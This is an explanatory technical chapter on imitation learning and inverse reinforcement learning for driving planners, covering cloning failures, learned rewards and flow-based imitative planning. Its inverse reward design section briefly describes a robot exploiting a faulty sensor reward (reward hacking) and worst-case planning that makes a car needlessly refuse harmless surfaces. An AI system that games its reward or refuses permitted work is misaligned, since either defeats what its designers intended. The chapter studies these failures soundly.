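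Extra information can make a cloned driver worse. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained planners with and without the car's own speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn. They tested them on nuPlan, which scores driving out of 100, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded movements. The extra inputs lowered the score of a cloned transformer network from 61.3 to 54.8 and that of a simpler cloned network from 54.9 to 53.6. But when the simpler network drove in a simulator during training, the same inputs raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4.

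This pattern fits causal confusion. When a policy practises, a bad rule such as staying stationary leaves it far behind the expert, and training can use that result to correct the rule. A cloned policy is trained without acting, so it gets no such correction. However, the experiment doesn't show which shortcuts the networks used, and the drop for the simpler network was small.

### What the teacher passes on

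Cloning copies bad habits as faithfully as good ones. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a network that stops properly has a higher loss than one that rolls through. Collecting more recordings from the same drivers makes the network copy this fault more accurately. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues is only that performance will be close to the expert's, whether the expert is good or bad.

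Copying an expert may not limit a policy to the expert's skill. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, trained policies at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A segment counted as a success if the car followed its assigned route without colliding or leaving the road. On a set of 18,593 segments where more than one route was possible, their best policy succeeded on 97.1% when assigned the expert's own route, compared with 95.7% for the expert.

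The policy beat the expert only because it missed the assigned route less often, in 1.9% of segments compared with 4.0%. An imitator can evidently avoid some of the expert's occasional mistakes. But this policy was much less safe, colliding in 0.67% of segments compared with the expert's 0.01%.

A learner that copies a perfect expert can still act wrongly if the two have different information. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, call this difference the imitation gap and give the example of a car that must drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. The expert could see far ahead and drove fast. The learner should slow down, but no recording shows a driver slowing down because of poor visibility. Smaller gaps occur all the time. For example, a human driver may react to a horn that a car without a microphone can't detect.

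Grislain and colleagues isolated the problem in a maze experiment. The expert always knows where the goal is and walks straight to it. The learner sees only a small area around itself, so it should explore until the goal comes into view. A policy cloned from this expert never learned to explore and scored well below the best possible with its limited view. When the expert had the same limited view, the cloned policy quickly reached the best possible score.

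DAgger would not help here, because an expert who knows where the goal is would keep labelling the direct route as correct. The same applies to an expert in clear weather who labels the decisions of the car in fog. The learner needs another source of information on what to do when it can't see.

The IGDrivSim benchmark deliberately creates such gaps in a simulator that replays recorded human driving. It limits the car's view to a circle or a cone, adds errors to its estimate of its own position, or hides other vehicles at random. Grislain and colleagues found that cloned policies struggled to learn safe driving under these limits. Adding a simple penalty for collisions and leaving the road reduced the failures. The penalty is a hand-written reward, but it covers only those two faults, and the policy still learns the rest of its driving from the demonstrations.

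### Giving an imitator a destination

None of this specifies where the car should go. Codevilla and colleagues did that by giving the network a command as a second input, so π_θ(a | o) in the loss becomes π_θ(a | o, g), where g is the goal.

Goal relabelling avoids the need to label each driver's intention by using the place where a recorded trajectory ended as its goal. A recording of a car that ended up outside a school becomes a demonstration of how to drive to the school, whatever the driver had in mind. One long recording supplies many goals, since any later position can serve as the goal for any earlier one. However, the method treats every outcome as intended, even if the driver was just stuck behind a lorry.

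Route conditioning gives the network the whole path to follow. Bronstein and colleagues used a map that linked lane positions by manoeuvres, such as staying in the lane, turning or changing lanes. A search algorithm found the route with the shortest expected travel time, and the human experts tried to follow it during recording. The network received the same route as a sequence of points. On 82,198 ordinary segments, adding the route cut a cloned policy's route failures from 9.6% to 0.7%, but its collision rate stayed at about 4.6%.

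These methods are all still supervised learning, so they are reliable only for combinations of scene and goal like those in the data. A command network learns "turn left" from cars that were approaching a left turn, usually in a suitable lane, so its output is unreliable if the command comes when the car is in the right-hand lane beside a lorry. It also has no input for "stop behind the white van". With relabelled goals, a designer can specify any point on the map, including one on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, but few or no recorded drives ended in such places. Even a route made of familiar turns can be new for the scene, because the experts always tried to take the fastest route.

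Bronstein and colleagues measured the effect by assigning routes that the experts had not tried to follow. The starting scenes were identical, but the success rate of a cloned policy with route conditioning fell from 92.2% to 80.3%, and its collision rate rose from 4.9% to 11.1%. The success rate of their best policy fell from 97.1% to 89.7%. Policies that received no route followed the expert's original route successfully about 70% of the time, but the new route only 20% to 25% of the time. Other features of the scene, such as the movements of nearby cars, apparently indicated where the expert had gone. A test that uses only the expert's routes can therefore make a policy look better at following instructions than it is.

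The drop on new routes was partly an artefact of the simulation, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not make room for a car taking a different route. When the Waymo researchers let the nearest eight road users react, in a separate set of 4,406 busy segments, the best policy's success rate on new routes rose from 78.1% to 85.7% and its collision rate fell from 14.1% to 7.3%. They report that a gap between familiar and new routes remained.

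### Practising in a simulator

Closed-loop training aims to reduce drift by letting the policy drive in a simulator while it learns. Unlike DAgger, it does not require a person to label each situation, but it does require some other way to judge whether the policy's driving resembles an expert's.

Bronstein and colleagues trained a network called a discriminator to distinguish situations in the policy's simulated drives from situations in the recordings. They trained the policy to produce situations that the discriminator would classify as recorded. Their simulator was differentiable, so the training algorithm could calculate how a small change to an early action would affect everything that followed. In theory, this kind of training matches the policy's occupancy measure, or how often it visits each state-action pair, to the expert's, so the error grows in proportion to the length of the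 drive instead of its square.

On the expert's own routes, cloning alone succeeded in 94.2% of ordinary segments, the discriminator alone in 97.5%, and the two combined in 98.2%, close to the expert's 98.6%. The collision rate fell from 4.6% with cloning alone to 0.77% with the combination, still about 15 times the expert's 0.05%. The combination gave the policy's adversarial loss twice as much weight as the cloning loss.

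An approach that needs far fewer resources is to switch between two cloned planners while driving. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Sequence of Expert* that the planner that best predicts recorded driving is often not the best in a closed-loop test, where its own actions determine what it sees next. The best closed-loop scores often came from versions saved early in training. Copies of one network, trained on the same data with different random starting values, predicted the expert about equally well but failed in different scenes.

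Li and colleagues train several copies of an imitation planner and pick the pair that works best together. In the setting that worked best, the two copies alternate at every planning step. If one tends to drift in a particular scene, the other may bring the car back before the drift builds up. Only one copy runs at a time, so decisions take no extra computing time. They report that this improved nearly every imitation planner they tried on nuPlan. But the method can't help in situations that neither copy has learned to handle, and the choice of pair depends on the scenes used to test them. Researchers often use the same nuPlan scenes to choose a planner and to report its score, so Li and colleagues created a separate set for choosing.

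Canevaro and colleagues used the recordings themselves as a reward. Their policy, DriveMLP, learns by reinforcement learning in a simulator where it controls the expert's car and every other vehicle replays its recorded movements. At each step, its reward is

r = 0.7 × exp(−d / 3k) + 0.3 × exp(−v / 4)

where d is the distance between the car and the expert's recorded position, k is how far the expert moved in that step, and v is the difference in speed in metres per second. A perfect match earns 1. If the speed is right but the car is off by as much as the expert moved in the step, it earns 0.80. Dividing by k allows larger errors at higher speeds. The reward covers every situation that the policy gets itself into, so it learns to return to the expert's path after an error.

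The exponential also discourages averaging. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and each path is a distance D from the middle. If the reward is minus the distance, driving down the middle earns −D. Always choosing one side also averages −D, because it matches the recording half the time and is off by 2D the other half. With the exponential and D equal to 3k, driving down the middle earns 0.37 for position, while always choosing one side averages 0.57.

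On nuPlan, with the same network and with other vehicles reacting to the car, cloning scored 32.4 and this method scored 86.5. The best earlier imitation planner, Flow Planner, scored 83.3 and took about 15 times as long to make a decision. When the other vehicles replayed recordings instead, Flow Planner matched this method on one set of scenes and beat it on another, 89.9 to 86.4. With reactive traffic, the simple hand-written reward from Jaeger and colleagues did better than this method, so staying close to the expert's path was not the best training signal available.

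The gain in resistance to drift was clearer. When large random errors were added to steering and acceleration, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner trained partly on artificially disturbed data, fell to nearly 40. DriveMLP sometimes brakes late, misses gaps at junctions and overshoots turns into the opposite lane.

The reward contains no traffic rules, but DriveMLP's training still uses some hand-written rules. A training drive ends with a penalty if the car collides, leaves the road or goes more than twice as fast as the expert. Without the rule for collisions, the score in reactive traffic fell from 86.5 to 79.1. The reward also can't be calculated for a drive to a place the expert did not go, because there is no recorded path to compare it with.

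## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A reward that captured what the expert was trying to achieve could also score drives that the expert never made, which DriveMLP's reward cannot do. For example, if recordings showed how much delay drivers accept to avoid a left turn, a planner could apply the same trade-off on any road and to any destination.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. They treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties such as metres of progress or seconds over the lane line. The designer chooses the features and infers their weights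 from the demonstrations.

Suppose the reward in the junction example is one point per metre of progress, minus w points for each second over the line. Waiting for the oncoming car scores 5 and cutting the corner scores 20 − 2w, so if a driver who maximises this reward waits, w must be at least 7.5. Behind the broken-down lorry, standing still scores zero and overtaking scores 25 − 3w, so if the driver overtakes, w must be at most about 8.3. Together, the two recordings put w between 7.5 and about 8.3. A value of 8 therefore handles both situations, while the designer's guesses of 2 and 10 each got one wrong.

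### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with both recordings, because every trajectory then scores the same and whatever the driver does is optimal. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy outscores the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it is only a rule of thumb, and it works poorly when the expert makes mistakes and no sensible reward makes the recorded behaviour clearly the best.

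Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best. But Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other differences do change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the expert never visited. If the recordings include the junction but no lorry, a w of 8 and a w of 1,000 fit them equally well, but a car that uses 1,000 will wait behind the first lorry it meets.

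### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that experts always choose the best trajectory. In their model, the probability of a trajectory τ rises exponentially with its total reward:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. The name comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the recordings, and the principle selects the most spread-out one, which adds no preferences beyond those the averages require.

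Suppose there are two routes from a station to a hospital, and 90% of recorded drivers take the ring road while 10% go through the town. Dividing one probability by the other cancels Z:

0.9 / 0.1 = exp(R_ring − R_town)

The reward gap is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2. A reward of zero everywhere predicts an even split, so it no longer fits. Only the gap matters, so rewards of 2.2 and 0 fit exactly as well as 102.2 and 100. If the only difference between the routes is that the ring road is 11 minutes faster, each minute is worth 0.2 points. The model can then predict choices on a trip that nobody recorded. If one route on that trip is 5 minutes faster, the gap is 1 point, and about 73% of drivers should take the faster route.

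Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log P(τ) = R(τ) − log Z

Z is the same for every trajectory from a given starting point, so the log-probability of a trajectory equals its reward up to a constant. A planner can therefore use a learned probability model of expert trajectories to score trajectories, as Rhinehart and colleagues do.

Gleave and Toyer show that the probability of a demonstrator following a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's total reward, only if each action has one certain outcome. The obvious extension to uncertain outcomes multiplies exp(R) by the probability of the events along the trajectory, and it predicts reckless behaviour. Suppose a safe road scores 5, while a short cut scores 10 half the time and −100 the other half, for an average of −45. Half of exp(10) is about 11,000 and exp(5) is only 148, so the extended formula predicts that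 about 99% of drivers will take the short cut. A later version, maximum causal entropy, avoids this by valuing each action by its expected consequences.

### How training finds the weights

With only two routes, the difference in reward can be calculated from how drivers split between them, but a real road network has too many routes to list. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm starts with arbitrary feature weights. It works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn under those weights, then forwards from the start to predict how often drivers will use each stretch of road. These frequencies give the predicted average of each feature, such as miles of motorway per trip. The algorithm compares these averages with those in the recordings and adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference. If drivers use more motorway than predicted, the weight on motorway goes up.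 The process repeats until the averages match.

In the hospital example, the only feature is 1 for the ring road and 0 for the town. With a weight of 0, the model predicts that 50% of drivers take the ring road, which is 0.4 below the recorded share of 90%. Adding 0.4 to the weight raises the prediction to 60%. The difference is now 0.3, so the weight becomes 0.7 and the prediction 67%. The steps shrink as the prediction approaches 90% and the weight approaches 2.2.

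If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, a learned policy that matches the expert's feature averages earns as much of that reward on average as the expert does, even if the algorithm has found the wrong weights. The guarantee covers only the kinds of trips in the recordings, and it fails if the expert cares about something the designer left out of the features.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and they described each route with 22 features covering road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. They assumed that the feature weights don't depend on the destination, so one set could serve every trip. A cloned policy doesn't separate the goal from the driver's general preferences in this way.

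The maximum-entropy model predicted the most probable route for each of 7,403 test trips from its start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the real route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest route. A rival model that assigned probabilities one turn at a time scored 77.3% and 50.4% on the same two measures. That model favours routes with fewer junctions. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, it gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives all three the same probability.

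### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward function has also provided information about what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations:

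P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", V is the true reward a robot would earn on average in the training environment by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The calculation is difficult because it must include every reward the designer could have written. One approximation uses inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats this behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers a reward from them.

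Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that has to reach a target on a map of square tiles. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and gives a higher reward for shorter routes and for driving on dirt rather than grass. The real world also contains lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that follows the reward as written drives straight through the lava.

On the training map, a robot behaves the same way whether lava is worth −100, 0 or +100, because the map has no lava. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about lava's true value. It does give evidence about grass, because a different weight on grass would have led to different routes. The robot then samples plausible true rewards and looks for a route that scores well even under the worst of them. A route through lava scores very badly under some of the sampled rewards, so the robot goes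 around the lava.

The same reasoning prevented a simple form of reward hacking. In one version, two sensors gave matching readings for every tile on the training map, but on the test map one sensor misidentified some tiles as the target while the other classified them as grass. The designer's reward relied on the sensor that made the error. Since a reward based on the other sensor would have worked equally well in training, the robot went to a tile that both sensors identified as the target.

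In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each tile. It still avoided lava fairly well when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every tile as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava tile as the target.

Hand-written rewards for driving have similar gaps. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a designer who forgets to specify that a car should slow down on wet roads. The paper proposes letting the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combining them by treating each as evidence about the intended reward. This is easier than finding one reward that works everywhere, but someone still has to think of including wet roads.

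Planning for the worst case can also make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. A car built this way might refuse to drive on unfamiliar road surfaces, even harmless ones. Their method assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the available features, and that designers make random mistakes rather than systematic ones.

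### Telling preferences from mistakes

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. For example, the same recording of a driver rolling through a stop sign could come from someone who values the seconds saved more than obeying the sign, or from someone who wants to stop at every sign but is careless.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this objection precise. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour, including all their biases. Together these produce the person's policy π:

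p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. The same policy also fits a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. A third explanation reverses both the planner and the reward, since a person who skilfully pursues R behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

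Recording a driver overtaking a lorry would reduce the ambiguity about w, but more recordings can't settle the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because their result applies even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't distinguish a sensible reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and reversing both adds only a few characters. A program for a planner that ignores its reward is little longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies. They argue for this last claim from psychology but don't prove it, though the problem of opposite rewards doesn't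 depend on it.

Practical methods avoid the problem by assuming a planner, usually that people are optimal or that they make random errors, with worse errors being rarer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an expert can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward is wrong. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that a very small departure can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

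Under the two-route formula, small differences in behaviour can imply large differences in reward. If a driver cuts the corner at one junction in 1,000, the implied reward gap between waiting and cutting is ln 999, or 6.9. For a driver who cuts it at one in a million, the gap is 13.8. The two drivers behave differently at fewer than 0.1% of junctions, but one inferred gap is twice the other. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the model treats anything people do repeatedly as a preference. If drivers avoid a quick back road only because they don't know about it, the model gives the road a low reward, and further recordings of the same drivers reinforce the error.

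Armstrong and Mindermann don't rule out inferring rewards from demonstrations. People often agree about what someone wanted and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A designer could build in a few of these, such as the assumption that drivers don't want to crash, and infer the rest from data.

Other researchers collect different kinds of evidence. Gleave and Toyer suggest asking people to compare pairs of behaviours, which can cover situations the demonstrations missed but takes more effort from the user. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a robot that works through a series of tasks and receives a new demonstration whenever its behaviour surprises its user. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes Masked IRL, which adds a verbal instruction to the demonstrations and uses a language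 model to select the features that matter. All of these help with situations the expert never met, but they help to identify mistakes only if people make fewer or different mistakes when they compare, correct or explain than when they demonstrate.

The objection also matters less when a car only has to drive as people do on familiar roads, because the competing explanations all predict the same behaviour there. It matters more when a planner applies the inferred reward to new situations or optimises it more thoroughly than the expert did. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that neither ambiguity nor wrong assumptions about the expert can realistically be eliminated, except possibly in very narrow domains. Choosing a comfortable speed in a marked lane may be narrow enough, but deciding when to break a traffic rule probably isn't.

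### Learned rewards in recent vehicles and robots

The original training loop solves a planning problem every time it changes the weights, which is slow for a vehicle that can move in any direction at any speed. A common shortcut is to generate a limited set of candidate trajectories, so that Z becomes a short sum. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses this shortcut to fit the cost weights of a small vehicle's planner. At each recorded moment, the candidate closest to what the human driver did is treated as the driver's choice, and training maximizes the probability of these choices. A small penalty on large weights keeps them from growing without limit if a driver is perfectly consistent.

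In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the self-driving company Motional used a similar method. A tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones, proposes safe candidate trajectories. A neural network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like one. The researchers tested the system on more than 500 miles of roads around Las Vegas and report that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared.

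In TreeIRL, Tomov and colleagues rely on the search for most of the safety and progress, and on the learned score mainly for comfort. DriveIRL, an earlier system with a similar learned score and a simpler way of proposing candidates, drove comfortably, but its safety driver had to take over several times. Adding a hand-written filter to remove dangerous candidates made DriveIRL much safer. The tests of TreeIRL covered following a lane and adjusting speed to other traffic, so they provide little evidence about whether a learned reward can handle a contested left turn.

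Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, taught robot arms without hand-chosen features, a written reward or any record of the expert's actions. The learned reward is a neural network that scores each change from one moment to the next. Training raises the scores of changes seen in the demonstrations and lowers those of changes seen in the robot's own attempts. The robot learns a dynamics model at the same time, and uses it with the learned reward to plan by sampling sequences of actions.

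With Han and colleagues' method, the robot learned in under 40 minutes of training to pick up an object and put it in place with a success rate of 82%, averaged over three training runs. A cloned policy that also had the expert's actions reached 12%. A reinforcement-learning method that had the demonstrations, the actions and a separate reward never succeeded in the same amount of practice. In the first few minutes, the robot behaved like the cloned policy, continuing the demonstrated motion even when it had missed the object. After about ten minutes, it had learned to retry the grasp. On the easier task of pushing a block, cloning reached 94% and Han and colleagues' method reached 100%.

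These figures are for the best version saved during each run, which Han and colleagues chose afterwards by testing. The final versions scored 68% on picking and placing and 62% on pushing, and the pushing score was well below that of cloning. Choosing when to stop is still an unsolved problem for this method, because performance can decline late in training.

Han and colleagues also trained a robot that could already push a block one way to push it the other way. It reached 90% in about 20 minutes, while a robot trained from scratch needed 50 minutes to reach 88%. They think most of the benefit came from what the robot had learned about recognising and moving objects. The robot still had to learn a new reward from demonstrations of the new task, so the experiment doesn't show that an inferred reward can direct a robot to a goal nobody has demonstrated.

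## Planning with a learned model of expert behaviour

Rhinehart and colleagues developed a way to reach such goals without writing or inferring a reward for good driving. They trained a network, which they call an imitative model, to calculate the probability density of any trajectory, a measure of how typical it would be of an expert in the same scene. At run time, a planner searches for a trajectory that has a high density and reaches the goal.

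Training does not use the goal. At a junction, some recorded cars turn left, some turn right and some go straight on, and the model learns that all three are normal. The recordings therefore need no labels or commands.

### Fitting a density to recorded driving

The expert was CARLA's built-in autopilot program. Rhinehart and colleagues ran it for more than 900 episodes of 100 seconds in one simulated town, among 100 other vehicles, and used 60,701 scenes for training. Each scene pairs an observation φ with the trajectory s that followed. A trajectory consists of 40 positions with two coordinates each, or 80 numbers. The observation includes the car's recent positions and a grid built from a laser scan. Each cell holds one count of reflections from ground level and another of reflections from above it.

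The observation also includes the state of the traffic light. Rhinehart (2019), in *Jointly Forecasting and Controlling Behavior by Learning from High-Dimensional Data*, explains that an earlier network lacked this input and could not react to lights. Adding it made the model more likely to stop at red lights. It also fixed cases in which the model showed no preference for moving forward once the car had stopped.

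Training adjusts the network to make this sum as large as possible:

log q(s¹ | φ¹) + … + log q(sᴺ | φᴺ)

Superscripts index the recordings, and q(s | φ) is the density of trajectory s given observation φ. This maximum-likelihood objective uses the same logarithm as the behaviour-cloning loss, but with the opposite sign and with whole trajectories instead of single actions.

The density of a trajectory measures how much probability is concentrated around it. The probability of any exact trajectory is zero, because positions vary continuously. The total probability over all trajectories must be 1, so the network can raise the density of the recorded trajectories only by lowering the density of others.

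Maximum likelihood training only weakly penalises a model for giving probability to bad trajectories, as Rhinehart, Kitani and Vernaza (2018) recognised when they designed *R2P2*. Suppose a model puts half its probability on sensible trajectories and half on trajectories that hit obstacles. Its density for each recorded trajectory is half what it could be, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or only about 0.69. But a planner that uses this model may score hitting an obstacle as highly as staying on the road.

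In *R2P2*, Rhinehart and colleagues therefore added a second training term, which penalises the model for generating trajectories through places where a simpler, separately fitted model predicts that cars rarely go. An early version of *Deep Imitative Models* kept this term, but Rhinehart's later account describes training by likelihood alone.

### Turning noise into a trajectory

The network is an autoregressive flow, which converts random numbers into a trajectory one position at a time. It computes each position from the observation, the earlier positions and some fresh noise:

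sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ₋₂) + mₜ + σₜzₜ

The first two terms continue the car's motion at the same speed in the same direction. The network supplies mₜ, a correction to that motion, and σₜ, which sets the size and direction of the random variation. The noise zₜ is a pair of numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 1 metre in a tenth of a second. If its last two positions along the road were 0 and 1 metres, the constant-velocity terms put its next position at 2 metres. If the light ahead is red and the network outputs a correction of −0.02 metres, equivalent to braking at 2 metres per second squared, the prediction becomes 1.98 metres. If σ is 0.01 metres and the noise sample is 1.5, the noise adds 0.015 metres, so the car's next position is 1.995 metres.

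The constant-velocity assumption gives training a good starting point, because most cars change speed and direction very little over a tenth of a second. The network only has to learn when drivers brake, accelerate or turn. It can depart from the assumption if the recordings show otherwise.

*PRECOG* (Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues, 2019) points out that whole trajectories can fall into separate groups even though each step follows a single bell curve. At a fork, noise in the first few steps may push the car slightly to the left. The network bases its next correction on this new position and steers further left. Other noise leads to the right-hand road, and few trajectories end up between the two roads.

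To find the density of a given trajectory, the software runs the flow backwards. It subtracts the predicted position at each step from the actual one and divides by σₜ, which recovers the noise that would have produced the trajectory. The log density is then

log q(s | φ) = [log n(z₁) − log |det σ₁|] + … + [log n(z₄₀) − log |det σ₄₀|]

where n is the density of the standard bell curve and |det σₜ| measures how much σₜ stretches an area. Stretching the noise over a larger area thins it out, so the formula subtracts the stretch. In one dimension, with σ equal to 0.1 metres, a position exactly where the model predicted has a density of 3.99 per metre. A position 0.1 metres away has a density of 2.42, and one 0.5 metres away has a density of about 0.000015.

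The calculation works only if the flow is invertible, meaning that every trajectory comes from exactly one set of noise values. If σₜ were zero, the noise would have no effect and nobody could recover it, so the network computes σₜ so that it is never zero. The calculation is also quick. Later noise can't change earlier positions, so the software needs only 40 small determinants instead of one large one.

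The planner needs a density it can compute, because it has to compare plans. Many generative models can produce realistic trajectories but can't give the exact density of a trajectory they didn't generate. The density must also be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how a small change to a plan would affect its density. Any model with both properties could replace the flow.

### From Bayes' rule to a plan

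The planner looks for the trajectory that is most probable given both the scene and the fact that the car achieves its goal G. Bayes' rule expresses that probability in terms of two simpler ones:

p(s | G, φ) = q(s | φ) × p(G | s, φ) / p(G | φ)

The first factor is the learned density, which Rhinehart and colleagues call the imitation prior when they use it for planning. The second is the goal likelihood, a function the user supplies at run time to measure how well a trajectory meets the goal. The denominator is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the best plan is the trajectory with the largest value of

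log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ)

At the junction from the first section, suppose the learned model assigns a log density of 100 to going straight on, 99 to waiting and then turning left, and 85 to cutting the corner. The goal is a position just inside the left-hand road, and its log-likelihood is −60, −1 and 0 under the same three plans. The totals are 40, 98 and 85, so the planner chooses to wait and turn. Going straight on is the most typical plan but doesn't reach the goal. Cutting the corner gets closest to the goal, but it is untypical enough to be rejected without a hand-written penalty for crossing the lane line.

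The balance between the prior and the goal likelihood depends on how much each term changes from plan to plan, not on its average size. Over about 8,000 rounds of planning in one experiment, the chosen plans had an average log density of about 104 under the prior and an average goal log-likelihood of −4. Rhinehart takes this to show that the prior mostly dominates, but the size of a log density depends on the units. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would change the 104 to about −264, and the planner would still choose the same plans.

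A density also favours predictable behaviour, which is not always the most common. Suppose half the experts stop and half drive on, and the stopped cars' positions vary a tenth as much in all 80 coordinates. The log density of stopping is then higher by 80 × ln 10, or about 184, although both choices are equally common. The example is extreme, but it shows that the plan with the highest density can be too passive unless the goal favours moving forward.

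### Searching over the noise

The planner uses gradient ascent because trying plans at random would be slow with 80 numbers to choose. Gradient ascent makes many small changes, each in the direction that raises the total fastest. Rhinehart and colleagues apply these changes to the noise values, rather than to the positions directly, and let the flow convert the noise values into positions.

Changing a single position creates a jerk. If the planner moved one position forward by 10 centimetres and left the rest alone, the car would have to accelerate by an extra 10 metres per second squared in one step, brake by an extra 20 in the next and accelerate by an extra 10 in the one after, so the density would fall sharply. Changing the noise has a smoother effect because the constant-velocity terms carry the change forward. If the network's corrections stay the same, an extra push of 1 centimetre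 at the fifth step makes the car 0.1 metres per second faster from then on and moves the end of the plan by 36 centimetres.

The noise values are also on the same scale, which usually helps gradient methods. Rhinehart and colleagues expected this to improve the search, though they did not formally compare the two approaches.

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one, so the starting noise can affect the result. In an early version of the system, the planner searched separately for a plan to each of several waypoints and kept the plan with the best total.

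### The driving loop

The complete system repeats these steps:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Use the route planner to convert the next part of the route into a goal.
3. Draw a set of noise values at random.
4. Convert the noise into a trajectory, add its log density to its goal log-likelihood, and change the noise slightly to raise the total. Repeat until the total stops improving.
5. For a fixed number of control steps, steer and accelerate or brake to follow the trajectory.
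6. If the car has not arrived, return to step 1.

The route planner runs a standard search for a path through the road map. It can ignore traffic because the observation in step 1 goes to the imitative model.

The controller in step 5 is equally simple. It picks a target position some way along the plan and sets the car's speed by dividing the distance to the target by the number of time steps to get there. If the target is 12 metres ahead and ten steps away, the car should travel at 12 metres per second. The controller adds throttle if the car is slower than this and brakes if it is faster. It steers in proportion to the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the target.

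The planner's output is easier to inspect than a steering angle because an engineer can draw the planned path on a map before the car follows it. A low score for the best plan can also serve as a warning. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest stopping the car if no plan reaches a minimum score.

### Ways to specify a goal

The user can change the goal likelihood without retraining the model. Rhinehart and colleagues describe seven kinds, which the user can combine by adding their logarithms.

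| Goal | What the user supplies | What the planner looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Points | One or more positions | The most expert-like plan that ends exactly on one of them |
| Line segments | Stretches of a route | The most expert-like plan that ends on one of them |
| Region | A polygon on the map | The most expert-like plan that ends inside it or on its edge |
| Gaussian goal | A position and a tolerance | An expert-like plan that ends near the position |
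| State sequence | Several successive positions and a tolerance | An expert-like plan whose last steps pass near them in order |
| Mixture | Several alternative positions and a tolerance | An expert-like plan that ends near any one of them |
| Added cost | A cost for each place on the map | An expert-like plan that avoids costly places |

A state sequence can control how the car arrives as well as where. If the last few positions are half a metre and 0.1 seconds apart, the car should arrive at 5 metres per second. A mixture lets the planner use other waypoints when some may be in bad places, such as on top of an obstacle.

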